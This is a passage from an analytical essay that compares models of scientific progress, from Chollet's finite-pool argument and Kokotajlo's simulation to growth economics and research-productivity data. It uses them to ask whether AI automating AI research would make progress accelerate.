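With χ = 0, this is the original model. With χ = 1, the extra ideas exactly offset the extra work, so any positive feedback from A causes acceleration. With χ = 2, as if every pair of fields were equally fruitful and cost nothing to explore, new fields cause acceleration even without that feedback (φ = 0). In that case, using the earlier values (s = 0.1, b = 0.05, ten fields and ten advances a year at the start), performance reaches infinity in year 20. Weitzman's cost limit would prevent this, because χ would fall once there were more pairs than researchers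 could afford to test.

A field can change from optional to required, as networking did for AI developers. A reliable finished component can make a field optional again, at least for people who use that component. For example, GPS engineers can leave the lasers inside atomic clocks to specialists until the engineers need a better clock than anyone makes.

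## Why do two simple models of science reach opposite conclusions?

Two people who work on AI have built simple models of science in which new fields open up discoveries and never add required work, yet their models give opposite results. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet concluded that science advances in a straight line and that a self-improving AI would stagnate. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group later published the AI 2027 forecast, wrote the simulation on LessWrong in which progress often ends in a near-vertical rise.

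### A pool that runs dry

Chollet wanted to explain why physics, in his judgement, advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, even though the number of scientists had grown much faster since 1900. That number doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. He suggested that discoveries within a field get exponentially harder, which cancels out the exponential growth in resources.

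To check, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact between 0 and 100 and requires between 0 and 100 points of effort. He had no data, so he made all values equally likely. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort to use over a career. Each takes the set of remaining discoveries that has the greatest total impact and requires no more than 100 points in total. Over 100 trials, the first researcher contributed 801 impact points on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

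Chollet called this an exponential decrease, but his own numbers don't fit one. An exponential decrease would shrink the contribution by the same factor each time, whereas the second researcher achieves 39 percent of what the first did, and the third 79 percent of what the second did. A short calculation gives a better description. Each researcher in effect takes every discovery whose impact is high enough relative to its cost, and the standard drops as the pool thins. Total impact after n researchers is then about

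816·√n.

This formula gives 816, 338 and 260 for the first three researchers, close to the simulated values, and 132 for the tenth. It holds for about 17 researchers, who together account for two thirds of the field's impact. After that, the pool of discoveries runs out. Chollet is right that a larger pool changes only the scale, but the scale matters because with a million discoveries, the square-root phase lasts for about 167,000 careers.

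During that phase, exponentially growing resources produce exponential rather than linear progress, though at half the growth rate. If total effort doubles every 20 years, total impact doubles every 40 years.

### How hard is "exponentially harder"?

Chollet's linear progress comes from a different assumption, which he states in words. He writes that each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next one by some factor. This is far from equivalent to saying that equal amounts of effort bring exponentially less impact, although he treats the two claims as strictly equivalent.

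If, for example, the first discovery takes 1 unit of effort and each equally important one after it takes twice as much as the last, ten discoveries take 1,023 units and twenty take about a million, but there is always another one to make. If instead the first unit of effort has an impact of 1 and each later unit has half the impact of the one before, the total impact never reaches 2, however much effort is made.

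The table compares both assumptions with the simulated pool. The last column is for the case where an AI does the research on fixed hardware, at a speed proportional to the total impact so far, as in Roth's model.

| How discoveries get harder | Total impact after effort E | If effort grows exponentially | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet's simulated pool, before it thins out | Proportional to √E | Exponential, at half the rate of effort | Linear |
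| Each equally important discovery costs twice as much as the last | Proportional to log E | Linear | Ever slower, but without limit |
| Each unit of effort brings half the impact of the last | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches the ceiling sooner | Stalls near the ceiling |

Only the middle row gives the linear progress that Chollet wanted to explain. In that row, the slope of the line depends on how fast effort grows, so progress should have become about 3.3 times faster when the number of scientists went from doubling every 50 years to growing tenfold every 50 years. Chollet doesn't mention this prediction, and instead describes a roughly constant rate going back to each field's foundation.

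### The AI that stagnates

For his self-improving AI, Chollet uses the bottom row. The AI rewrites its own code to include whatever it discovers. Its first discovery takes a time ΔT and adds an amount of knowledge K. Each later discovery adds less, by a factor f_i, so total knowledge levels off at some value C. Knowledge speeds up research, and a second factor, f_t, sets how strongly. After N discoveries the rate of progress is about

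C·K·f_t/(ΔT·f_i^N).

With f_i = 2, ten more discoveries cut the rate to about a thousandth. Nothing in the numerator can prevent this, because the cap on knowledge also caps speed, while each discovery keeps getting less valuable. Even if the AI were a million times faster than people, its progress would still fall to zero under this formula.

Chollet adds that the AI could progress linearly if its resources also multiplied by about f_i with every discovery. But the total amount there is to know is still C, so an AI progressing at a constant rate would learn all of it in a finite time.

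The conclusion is therefore already in the premise, which he states near the end as "there is only so much that one can discover about intelligence". This may well be true, but the limit could be slightly above human ability or enormously far above it, and he concedes that early progress could look exponential if enough big discoveries are available. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to a later essay by Chollet, uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of taking comfort from a limit of unknown height.

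Chollet also notes that an infinite pool would make progress proportional to effort. He doesn't pursue this, but this change alone reverses his result, because the AI then follows Roth's model with α = 1 and improves exponentially on fixed hardware.

The middle row can also give an explosion if knowledge multiplies research speed instead of adding to it. Suppose each discovery makes the next one f times as much work and makes research g times as fast. The next discovery then takes f/g times as long. With f = 2 and g = 1.5, each discovery takes a third longer than the last. With f = 2 and g = 3, each takes two thirds as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into three times the duration of the first. Comparing f with g is equivalent to comparing φ with b/s in the many-field model. Without an estimate of g, knowing that discoveries get harder (f above 1) is not enough to tell whether they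 will come faster or slower.

### Do paradigm shifts refill the pool?

Fields don't stay fixed, and Chollet saw that this "would be enough to invalidate the simple model". The invention of the transistor, for example, created a new field of things to do with transistors.

He answered by applying the same model one level up, to paradigm shifts. The model assumes a finite pool of possible shifts, and every researcher spends a little time looking for one. As the number of researchers grows rapidly, so does the number of shifts, but each matters exponentially less than the one before. The stock of available discoveries therefore grows only linearly, so science does too.

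This repeats the assumption that the total number of discoveries is finite instead of testing it, because a finite number of shifts that each open a finite pool still gives a finite total. The model also keeps shifts separate from ordinary research, so a discovery never opens a new pool, although the transistor was a discovery that opened one.

If every career's worth of research instead makes ten new discoveries possible, with the same random impacts and costs as the originals, the contribution of later researchers stops falling and levels off at about 258 impact points, slightly more than Chollet's third researcher achieved. With only one new discovery per career, it would level off at 50. In both cases progress becomes proportional to effort, as with an infinite pool, so exponentially growing effort brings exponential progress. Chollet's result holds only if the supply of new fields also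 runs out, and his post gives no independent reason to think it does.

### From empty pools to friction

Chollet wrote that somebody would need to gather data on the model, that he didn't have time to do it, and that readers should treat it as something from a random blog. He later added a note at the top of the post citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support.

In *François Chollet*, a 2019 AI Podcast interview, Chollet again said that science uses exponentially more resources to produce linear progress, but he put more weight on "exponential friction", his term for how improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He compared it to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance still limits its speed, and if someone removes the air, another limit takes over. In science, growing numbers of researchers spend more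 time keeping up with each other, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the cheap experiments have already been done.

This is a better argument than the finite-pool argument, because it doesn't require science to run out of discoveries. It is also close to the idea of required fields. But friction alone doesn't produce a straight line, because the result also depends on the feedback, as in the many-field model. Chollet told the interviewer that he was offering an intuition, not a mathematical proof.

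He also suggested in the AI Podcast interview that progress stays linear because the research community expects it to and adjusts resources to match. When investment falls, he said, someone steps in to make the easy discoveries that remain. That would explain why growing effort and growing difficulty cancel out. It would also make the historical record weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the record would only cover periods when people supplied just enough effort to keep progress linear, and AI could supply far more.

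Yudkowsky's 2017 reply, published by MIRI, used world GDP to argue against the claim about bottlenecks. GDP has grown exponentially, so every input the economy needs has either kept up or become unnecessary. This refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but not the claim that scientific progress is linear. If equally important discoveries each raise output by the same percentage, linear scientific progress produces exponential GDP growth. The reply broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blames human bureaucracy.

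The reply is stronger when it questions whether human science is a good guide to AI. Every new scientist has to spend decades learning from scratch, whereas what one AI system learns can be copied to others. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, since experiments would hold them back. His guess allows for a lot of friction but still implies much faster progress.

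In January 2025, Chollet launched Ndea, a company whose plans are hard to reconcile with his 2012 argument, which predicted that AI research by AI would soon stagnate. Ndea aims to build artificial general intelligence and use it for "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime". The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes its plan to become a "factory for rapid scientific advancement". According to the headline of Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia*, a repost of a news article, the company wants AI that keeps improving with "no bottlenecks in sight". Headlines exaggerate, though, and Chollet had always accepted that better tools can speed up research, since progress can become much faster and still be linear. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn the 2012 argument.

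### Kokotajlo's projects keep opening others

As in Chollet's model, easy projects get used up in Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* because they are done first. But finished projects also open new ones, and some of those are easy. This partly replenishes the supply of easy projects, which only shrinks in Chollet's model, and helps explain why Kokotajlo's runs stagnated only very early, if at all.

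Kokotajlo tried to slow progress by putting some types of task off limits, so that research could never speed them up, or could do so only after technology reached a set level. Progress shot up even when a substantial fraction of tasks stayed off limits. This left him unsure what to think, because he had thought that the rise came when almost every task had become doable and open to improvement. Amdahl's law would predict that, since it says that the parts of a job that can't speed up limit the whole.

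A likely explanation is that an off-limits task delays only the projects that contain it. If 30 percent of task types are off limits and projects draw their types at random, a project with three types avoids all the off-limits ones 34 percent of the time, while a project with ten types does so only 3 percent of the time. Simple projects can keep multiplying while complicated ones are delayed. The delay would not be visible in the chart of completed projects, because it counts both kinds equally.

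The result would change if no project could avoid such a task. Suppose every project includes one week of work that nothing can shorten. With a fixed budget of 100 projects at a time, the civilisation can then never finish more than 100 a week. Completed projects pile up in a straight line however fast everything else gets, which is Chollet's picture of science. (If the number of simultaneous projects grew with past successes, growth could still be exponential.)

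Kokotajlo's worry about hastily chosen probability distributions also deserves more attention than it got. Suppose that each finished project gives every task one new random draw, and the civilisation keeps the best draw so far. The draws could be durations or speeds, and a programmer could easily pick either without noticing that the choice matters. If they are durations from an exponential distribution, the shortest of 1,000 is on average a thousandth of the mean, so the task becomes about a thousand times faster. If they are speeds from the same distribution, the fastest of 1,000 is on average only about 7.5 times the mean. On a fixed budget, the number of completed projects would grow exponentially in the first case and barely faster than linearly in the second.

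Some of the simulation's other simplifications work against rapid progress. For instance, each project has just one list of tasks, whereas real researchers can often replace hard thinking with brute-force computing. Kokotajlo never saw exponential growth followed by stagnation, but he admitted that this might be because he hadn't tried to build a version that produced it.

One reader suspected that the program rules out a special project whose bonus makes every other task instantly solvable. Another pointed out that it leaves out laws and bureaucracy, which have become heavier over the past 50 years. A third thought the curves looked like the long-run growth of the world economy, which would make AI a faster part of an existing trend rather than a break from it. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, though some of his runs had grown at a steady exponential rate before they took off.

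The most serious objection was that a simulation like this mainly shows how arbitrary growing systems behave. If a thousand programmers each threw together a model of technology, the share that ended in stagnation would be, at best, a weak guide to the real world. Kokotajlo also had a narrower use in mind for his program. Critics often say that arguments for an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a single thing, or AI as a single system. His program makes neither assumption and still produces explosions, which shows that the assumptions aren't necessary, even if the program's settings are arbitrary.

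### The two models side by side

| | Chollet | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of discoveries | Finite, and researchers take the best first | Easy projects go first, but finished projects open others |
| Effect of new fields | They open new pools, but come from a finite pool themselves | New types of task open more projects, some of them easy |
| Feedback | Knowledge speeds up research until knowledge levels off | Finished projects keep speeding up tasks |
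| Result | Linear progress if resources grow exponentially; a self-improving AI stalls | Exponential or faster, even on a fixed budget |
| A change that reverses it | Research keeps opening new discoveries at a steady rate | Every project needs a task that research can't speed up |

In both models, any given line of research gets harder. The models differ on whether finishing research reliably creates more research worth doing, and on whether any unavoidable part of the work stays slow. Neither author measured either of these.

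Kokotajlo's later work puts numbers on the comparison between f and g. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that people working without AI help would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than the best human, and another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence. The second step is therefore five times as hard. But the forecast also estimates that AI would make research 25 times faster at the start of the first step and 250 times faster at the start of the second, a tenfold increase. At those speeds, the first step would take about nine months and the second less than five.

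The 80 percent ranges run from 2.3 to 380 years for the first step and from 2.4 to a million years for the second, so the data could just as easily support a slowdown. Other estimates of the feedback leave the question open too. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* an estimate by METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been improving at twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI help with code.

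## Do real research fields multiply and become harder to advance?

Economists built models with multiplying fields in the 1990s because earlier models did not match the data on economic growth. In the first research-based growth models, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, the growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers. But the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, and economic growth had not sped up.

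Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, suggested that a larger economy supports more kinds of product, and that each kind needs its own research. One of his examples was contraceptives. Users benefit from having more types to choose from, but if every type needs continued improvement, a larger market can absorb more research without growing any faster. Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson soon published similar models, which economists call "Schumpeterian". Their central equations, in simplified form, are

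growth rate of productivity = δ·R/N  and  N = L^β.

R is the number of researchers, N is the number of product lines, L is the population, and δ is how much each researcher contributes. If a fixed share of people do research, the growth rate is proportional to L^(1−β). At β = 1, product lines multiply as fast as people, so the number of researchers per line stays constant and growth is steady.

The economist Charles Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that this result holds only if β is exactly 1. If β is lower, the number of researchers per line keeps rising and growth speeds up with population, as in Romer's model. If β is higher, research per line shrinks and productivity growth falls to zero. The models also require that a given number of researchers improve a line by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Jones later called these two exact conditions a "double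 knife-edge".

The first condition matters less over a century than over an unlimited period. With β = 0.9, doubling the population raises the growth rate by only 7 percent, for example from 2 percent a year to 2.14 percent. That difference is too small to detect in real data, so the models can describe the past fairly well as long as β is close to 1.

In the many-field model, the first condition is met automatically if research effort grows at a steady rate, because the number of fields eventually grows at the same rate. With b = 0.05 and effort growing 5 percent a year, every field settles at one advance a year.

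Once effort stops growing, the Schumpeterian models predict that growth continues at the same rate forever, because a constant population creates no new product lines. In the many-field model, growth slows down because research itself keeps creating new fields. Its long-run predictions are therefore closer to those of Jones's own "semi-endogenous" model, in which product lines don't multiply but each percentage gain gets harder as technology advances.

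### Does steady growth need growing research?

*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) used American data to choose between the two theories. From 1953 to 2000, the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds, but productivity growth didn't fall. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 onwards. The Schumpeterian models predict this pattern because, in them, steady productivity growth requires a steady share of resources for research, not a growing number of researchers.

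Ha and Howitt also fitted both theories to the years before 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and used each fit to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous forecasts missed by almost twice as much on average as the other theory's, because they predicted a slowdown that didn't happen.

These results would also count against the many-field model, but they are fragile. Over the whole period, neither theory fitted much better than a simple trend line. When Ha and Howitt left out space and defence research, the remaining R&D rose steadily as a share of GDP. The Schumpeterian models can't easily explain that rise, although they still forecast better than the rival theory. The data also end during the productivity boom of the 1990s, which makes them a poor test of a theory that predicts a slowdown.

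Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that tested the theories against each other. Much of the evidence favoured Schumpeterian growth, but every study had at least one serious weakness, such as using the number of patents to measure new knowledge. His own tests, on the United States and 19 other countries from 1980 to 2014, favoured semi-endogenous growth. National statistics haven't settled the question and may never do so, because economies can take decades to approach their long-run growth rate.

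Theory also gives a reason to doubt the Schumpeterian explanation. In these models, consumers can make up for missing products with larger amounts of the remaining ones. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, noticed that society could then get explosive growth by dropping most product lines and moving their researchers to the rest. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, in such models, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. It's hard to believe that every country has missed this opportunity.

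This result doesn't arise in Young's original model, which assumes that extra researchers on the same product soon achieve almost nothing. It doesn't arise in the many-field model either, because developers can't drop a required field. An aircraft maker, for example, can stop offering one of its models but has to keep working on brakes. Counts of products are therefore weak evidence about b unless the products depend on one another.

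### Eighteen times the research for each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity for individual technologies as well as the whole economy. For each technology, they divided its growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the cost of a skilled worker, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains. Spending on equipment therefore counts as research effort.

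Their best-known case is Moore's law. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in about 43 years.

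The other cases include medicine and the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Van Reenen (2017), one of the four authors, explained in a brief with the same title that they chose areas with good measures of both research and results. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), continued improvement in both crop yields and medicine took ever more research spending. Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked.

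The chip figures give a rough value for one combination of the many-field model's parameters. In that model, the growth rate per unit of effort is proportional to A^(φ − b/s). Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research productivity halved slightly more than four times. Dividing the second number by the first gives

b/s − φ ≈ 0.2.

This is the strength of the drag minus the strength of the feedback, and the data can't separate the two. If better chips didn't help engineers design the next ones, b/s would be 0.2, but with strong feedback (φ = 1) it would be 1.2. The data also don't show where the drag comes from. With no feedback, chip making could have 18 times as many required fields as in 1971, or the same number with gains one eighteenth as large.

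Some of the decline may come from researchers duplicating each other's work more as the workforce grows, rather than from fields multiplying or becoming harder to advance. If the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers to the power 3/4, the exponent used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 18 times as many researchers make progress only about nine times as fast. The estimate then drops from 0.2 to 0.15.

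For the American economy as a whole, the same calculation gives a much larger number. According to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, the number of researchers has grown to 23 times its 1930 level without raising the growth rate. If productivity grew throughout at its postwar average of about 1.45 percent a year, b/s − φ is roughly 2.6. Transistor counts double every two years and national productivity only every 48, so a doubling means something quite different in each case, and the larger number doesn't mean that chips are 13 times easier to improve than everything else. But the sign doesn't depend on the units, and it is positive in both cases, which means that new technology didn't speed up research enough over these periods to make up for the growing difficulty. Growth continued because people kept adding researchers.

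### Percentages, patents and new products

Research productivity looks different if progress adds to technology instead of multiplying it. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. With the American level in 1947 set to 1, he found that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then, regardless of its level. On that trend, it would have reached about 2.8 in 2019, and its annual growth rate would have fallen from 2.45 percent to 0.9 percent.

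Philippon tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential to American productivity from 1947 to 1983. They fitted equally well, but only the straight line gave a good forecast for 1984–2019. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. He concluded that American productivity hasn't slowed down, because it was never growing exponentially. He found that the size of the yearly steps has changed only once since 1890, around 1930, when electricity had come into wide use.

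Measuring growth in additive terms makes the decline in research productivity smaller but doesn't remove it. Between 1953 and 2000, the yearly increase in productivity stayed the same while the number of American researchers grew more than fivefold, so each researcher added less than a fifth as much in 2000 as in 1953. Measured in percentages, each added less than a tenth as much, because the level of productivity had also doubled.

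Chip research became less productive per researcher if progress is measured in percentage growth, but more productive if it is measured in transistors added. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years while the workforce grew 18-fold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end than at the beginning. Percentage growth is the better measure if doubling the transistor count makes a chip more useful by about the same amount whatever the starting count, but the research data alone can't show whether it does.

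Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question the usual explanation more directly. They followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and split the path from research to growth into two steps, from R&D to patents and from patents to productivity growth. Firms got more patents from a given amount of R&D than before. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady. Instead, the growth that patents didn't explain fell across firms in general.

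EIG suggests several possible causes, including slower spread of good ideas between firms, slower growth in the supply of workers, and political protection for large companies. If these are the causes, the figure of 2.6 for the whole economy greatly overstates how much harder research has become. They are much less likely to explain the chip case, because transistor counts measure the technology itself, not how well firms turn it into sales.

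The many-field model can fit the findings about patents. If each patent represents an advance, advances needn't get harder to make. Later advances each raise overall performance by a smaller percentage, but in the long run a 1 percent increase in the cumulative number of advances still raises performance by s/b percent. Growth in patents should then be steadily linked to growth in productivity. But patents are a poor measure of advances, because firms can split one invention into several patents or apply for patents mainly to block competitors, and either practice could hide a real decline in ideas.

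Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, offer a way to reconcile falling research productivity with Schumpeterian growth. In their model, each product gets harder to improve until its maker runs out of ideas, but new firms keep arriving with new products that have room for improvement. For example, film cameras became more refined, and then digital cameras opened up years of work on sensors and software. Research productivity could therefore fall for every long-lived product that economists study while the whole economy grows steadily.

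This works only if new products start at a quality proportional to the current average. If they started at a fixed level, average quality would eventually stop growing, just as the many-field model reaches a ceiling when new fields start from scratch. In Aghion and colleagues' model, matched to American data, ending population growth of 1 percent a year lowers growth in output per person only from 2 percent to 1.78 percent.

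This is a plausible account of cameras, where the old technology leaves the market and frees its researchers. It fits AI development less well when a new speciality is needed alongside the old ones. Developers who need better training data, for instance, can't free up researchers for it by abandoning work on networking.

### More to learn before the first discovery

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he called the "burden of knowledge". People can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) summarises evidence that all three have happened. Researchers publish their first solo paper and win Nobel prizes at a later age, solo inventors less often hold patents in several fields, and teams have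 grown for both papers and patents. The evidence on age is more mixed for inventors than for academics.

Harrison then looked for the same pattern in AI. He collected 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, going back to 1983, and 1,422 widely cited preprints from 2012 onwards. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster among the preprints. Other researchers had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

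A reader replied that changing habits could explain this, since students now need more publications and can easily get them by joining each other's projects. The reader also suspected that the number of AI papers has grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison agreed that he had worded his conclusion too strongly, but pointed out that academic customs can't explain why teams of inventors have grown as well. The AI data are weak evidence, mainly because Harrison didn't measure the authors' age or specialisation.

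The many-field model assumes that an advance in one field takes the same effort however many other fields exist. Suppose instead that each advance needs people from several specialities, and that team size grows as N^0.2, where N is the number of fields. A thirtyfold increase in N would then double team size. With b/s = 0.5, the feedback needed for acceleration would rise from φ = 0.5 to 0.6.

Specialisation is harder to interpret. When one field splits into two narrower ones, N appears to rise, but the total work may not change. A new speciality counts as a new required field only if it adds work that nobody had to do before.

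### Which parts of AI have improved?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress usually give a single figure, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, breaks this figure into parts, drawing heavily on a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The post's author disclaims any expertise in training language models.

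One of its examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Nanochat, a recent program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post offers a guess at how the saving breaks down.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
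| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |

These factors multiply to 600. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about a third of the progress and learning algorithms for a quarter. If this breakdown is roughly right, several fields have contributed and none has dominated.

Individual advances vary greatly in size. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a very large improvement in 2017. According to the post, better learning algorithms have since produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Using only part of the network for each word contributed a factor of two or three, while five other well-known refinements together contributed less than a factor of 1.5, or at most about 8 percent each on average.

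The value of an advance can also depend on progress elsewhere. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. If that advantage was ten times larger at 2025's training scale than at 2018's, some methods of measurement would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years even if the algorithms had not changed. The many-field model leaves out this effect, because every advance in it has the same s whatever the state of the other fields.

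The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a more direct measurement. At one point, 21 innovations had cut the training time fifteenfold. They changed nearly every part of the process, from the network's design to the number format and the software library. The average innovation therefore made training about 14 percent faster, a gain of 0.13 in log performance. This overall gain is s/N in the many-field model. If training had ten equally important fields, s would be ten times larger, or 1.3.

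Some evidence suggests that such gains shrink. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examined world records in 25 categories of video game speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible. Successive improvements shrank as a power of the number of earlier records. The history of AI benchmarks was too short to confirm the same pattern, though a model based on it predicted benchmark results better than one that assumed no further improvement. The model also implied that about one improvement in fifty would be more than ten times as large as recent ones.

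How much this slows progress depends on the power. Suppose the first record adds 0.1 to log performance. If every later record added the same amount, performance after 100 records would be about 22,000 times its starting value. If gains fall as one over the square root of the record's number, it would be 6.4 times the starting value. If they fall as one over the number itself, it would be 1.7 times, though it could still rise without limit as records continued. If they fall as one over the square of the number, performance would never exceed 1.18 times its starting value.

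The nanochat comparison, the speedrun and the game records can't reveal new required fields, because each has a fixed goal. Nanochat trains on a single machine, so its cost doesn't include the work of connecting thousands of chips. Developers had to learn to do that to train larger models rather than to make GPT-2 cheaper.

### Recurring work and new work

The clearest signs of spawning in AI come from work that other advances made necessary. The original Transformer could in principle handle very long texts, but it needed so much memory that the chips sat mostly idle. A 2019 change to the way it stores earlier words solved this but made the model's answers worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. The Transformer had created a problem that took at least two more advances to fix, and developers who wanted models to handle long texts couldn't ignore it.

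Fitting the code to the hardware is a never-ending job for a similar reason. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. The company now trains larger models, but its efficiency is no higher than before, so a chart of algorithmic progress would not show this work. If the company counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips in full, it counts the same progress twice. The forum post suggests that this may explain part of the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such improvements are worth about a factor of four a year.

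Recurring work slows progress differently from a new field. If every advance in scale makes one repair necessary, half of all advances only restore lost ground, and the average gain per advance halves. But the share of effort spent on repairs stays at half, so without new fields, progress would still be exponential in the number of advances, at half the rate. Each new required field permanently takes a further share of the effort. Recurring work could still change the outcome if new fields also appear, since halving s doubles b/s.

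Repairs would have the same effect as new fields only if each increase in scale broke more things than the last. The networking example may or may not meet this condition. Perhaps the same team redesigns the same connections for each generation of chips, or perhaps each generation also needs new specialists in cooling, power supply and recovery from hardware failures.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) comes closest to counting new fields. It builds an index from 8,858 combinations of an AI task and a dataset, such as playing a particular Atari game or translating English into German. The index rises when researchers improve a score or introduce a new test. It has doubled every two and a half to three years, while the number of AI papers has doubled only about every ten years.

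But the index combines the number of fields with performance in them, and it counts a new task as progress, whereas in the many-field model a new field makes further progress harder. Most of the tasks also aren't required. A company that builds a translation system doesn't need to work on Atari games, though it does need networking, which isn't an AI task. The number of tests could therefore grow much faster or much slower than the number of required fields.

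### What the data say about b and s

The table lists what each kind of evidence measures in terms of the many-field model.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | b/s − φ, plus the cost of duplicated work | About 0.2 |
| American productivity | The same, plus anything else that slows growth | About 2.6 |
| Patents per unit of R&D | Advances per unit of effort, if patents count advances | Rising |
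| NanoGPT speedrun | s/N, for a fixed goal | About 0.13 |
| Successive game records | How s changes within one fixed task | Falls as a power law |
| Team sizes | Perhaps how many fields an advance involves | Rising |
| Number of AI tests | New fields, mostly optional | Rising |

Some of these data are relevant to s, but none measures b. The examples from AI show that advances do create new required work, but they don't show how often this happens.

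Engineers could estimate the rate, b, by removing components one at a time from training recipes, as they already do, and seeing how much worse the results get. Doing this for the best recipes of different years, each at the scale it was built for, would show how many components each recipe needed. If a recipe from 2020 needed ten components and one from 2026 needed thirty, with 400 advances in between, b would be 20/400, or 0.05. The test would be expensive for the largest models, and it would miss work on chips and power supply that doesn't appear in the recipe.

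## What do the models imply once AI does AI research?

In the many-field model, progress accelerates when the feedback strength φ is larger than b/s, the drag from new fields. While people do AI research, φ is probably small. A better language model helps its developers write code, but the company still has the same number of developers. Once AI systems can replace them, a discovery that halves the computing power each system needs lets the company run twice as many on the same chips. Research labour then doubles whenever efficiency doubles, which could bring φ close to 1.

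The returns parameter r puts the same condition into one number:

r = φs/b.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. With the usual values of s = 0.1 and b = 0.05, r is 2φ, so automation that raises φ from 0.2 to 1 raises r from 0.4 to 2, even if problems stay as hard and each advance still creates as many new fields. The historical record for computer chips gives a value of about 0.2 for b/s − φ. If that figure is right, automation would only have to add a little more than 0.2 to φ for progress to accelerate, whatever φ was before.

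### How Forethought estimated r

The research group Forethought has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate r for AI software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) first compares how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. In the many-field model, performance grows s/b times as fast as effort when effort grows steadily and there is no feedback. Dividing the growth rate of software performance by that of research effort therefore gives s/b, which equals r if φ is 1.

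Software performance here means efficiency, or how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level. The table lists how long efficiency took to double in the studies Forethought collected.

| Area | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training) | 16 months |
| Language translation (training) | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go (training) | 4 months |
| Language models (training) | 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 |
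| Language models (cost of running them) | 3.6 months |

Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for language model software. It used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort, and concluded that software has probably grown faster than effort. If software doubles every six months, the ratio of software growth to effort growth is above 1 if effort took longer than six months to double, and 2 if effort doubled once a year.

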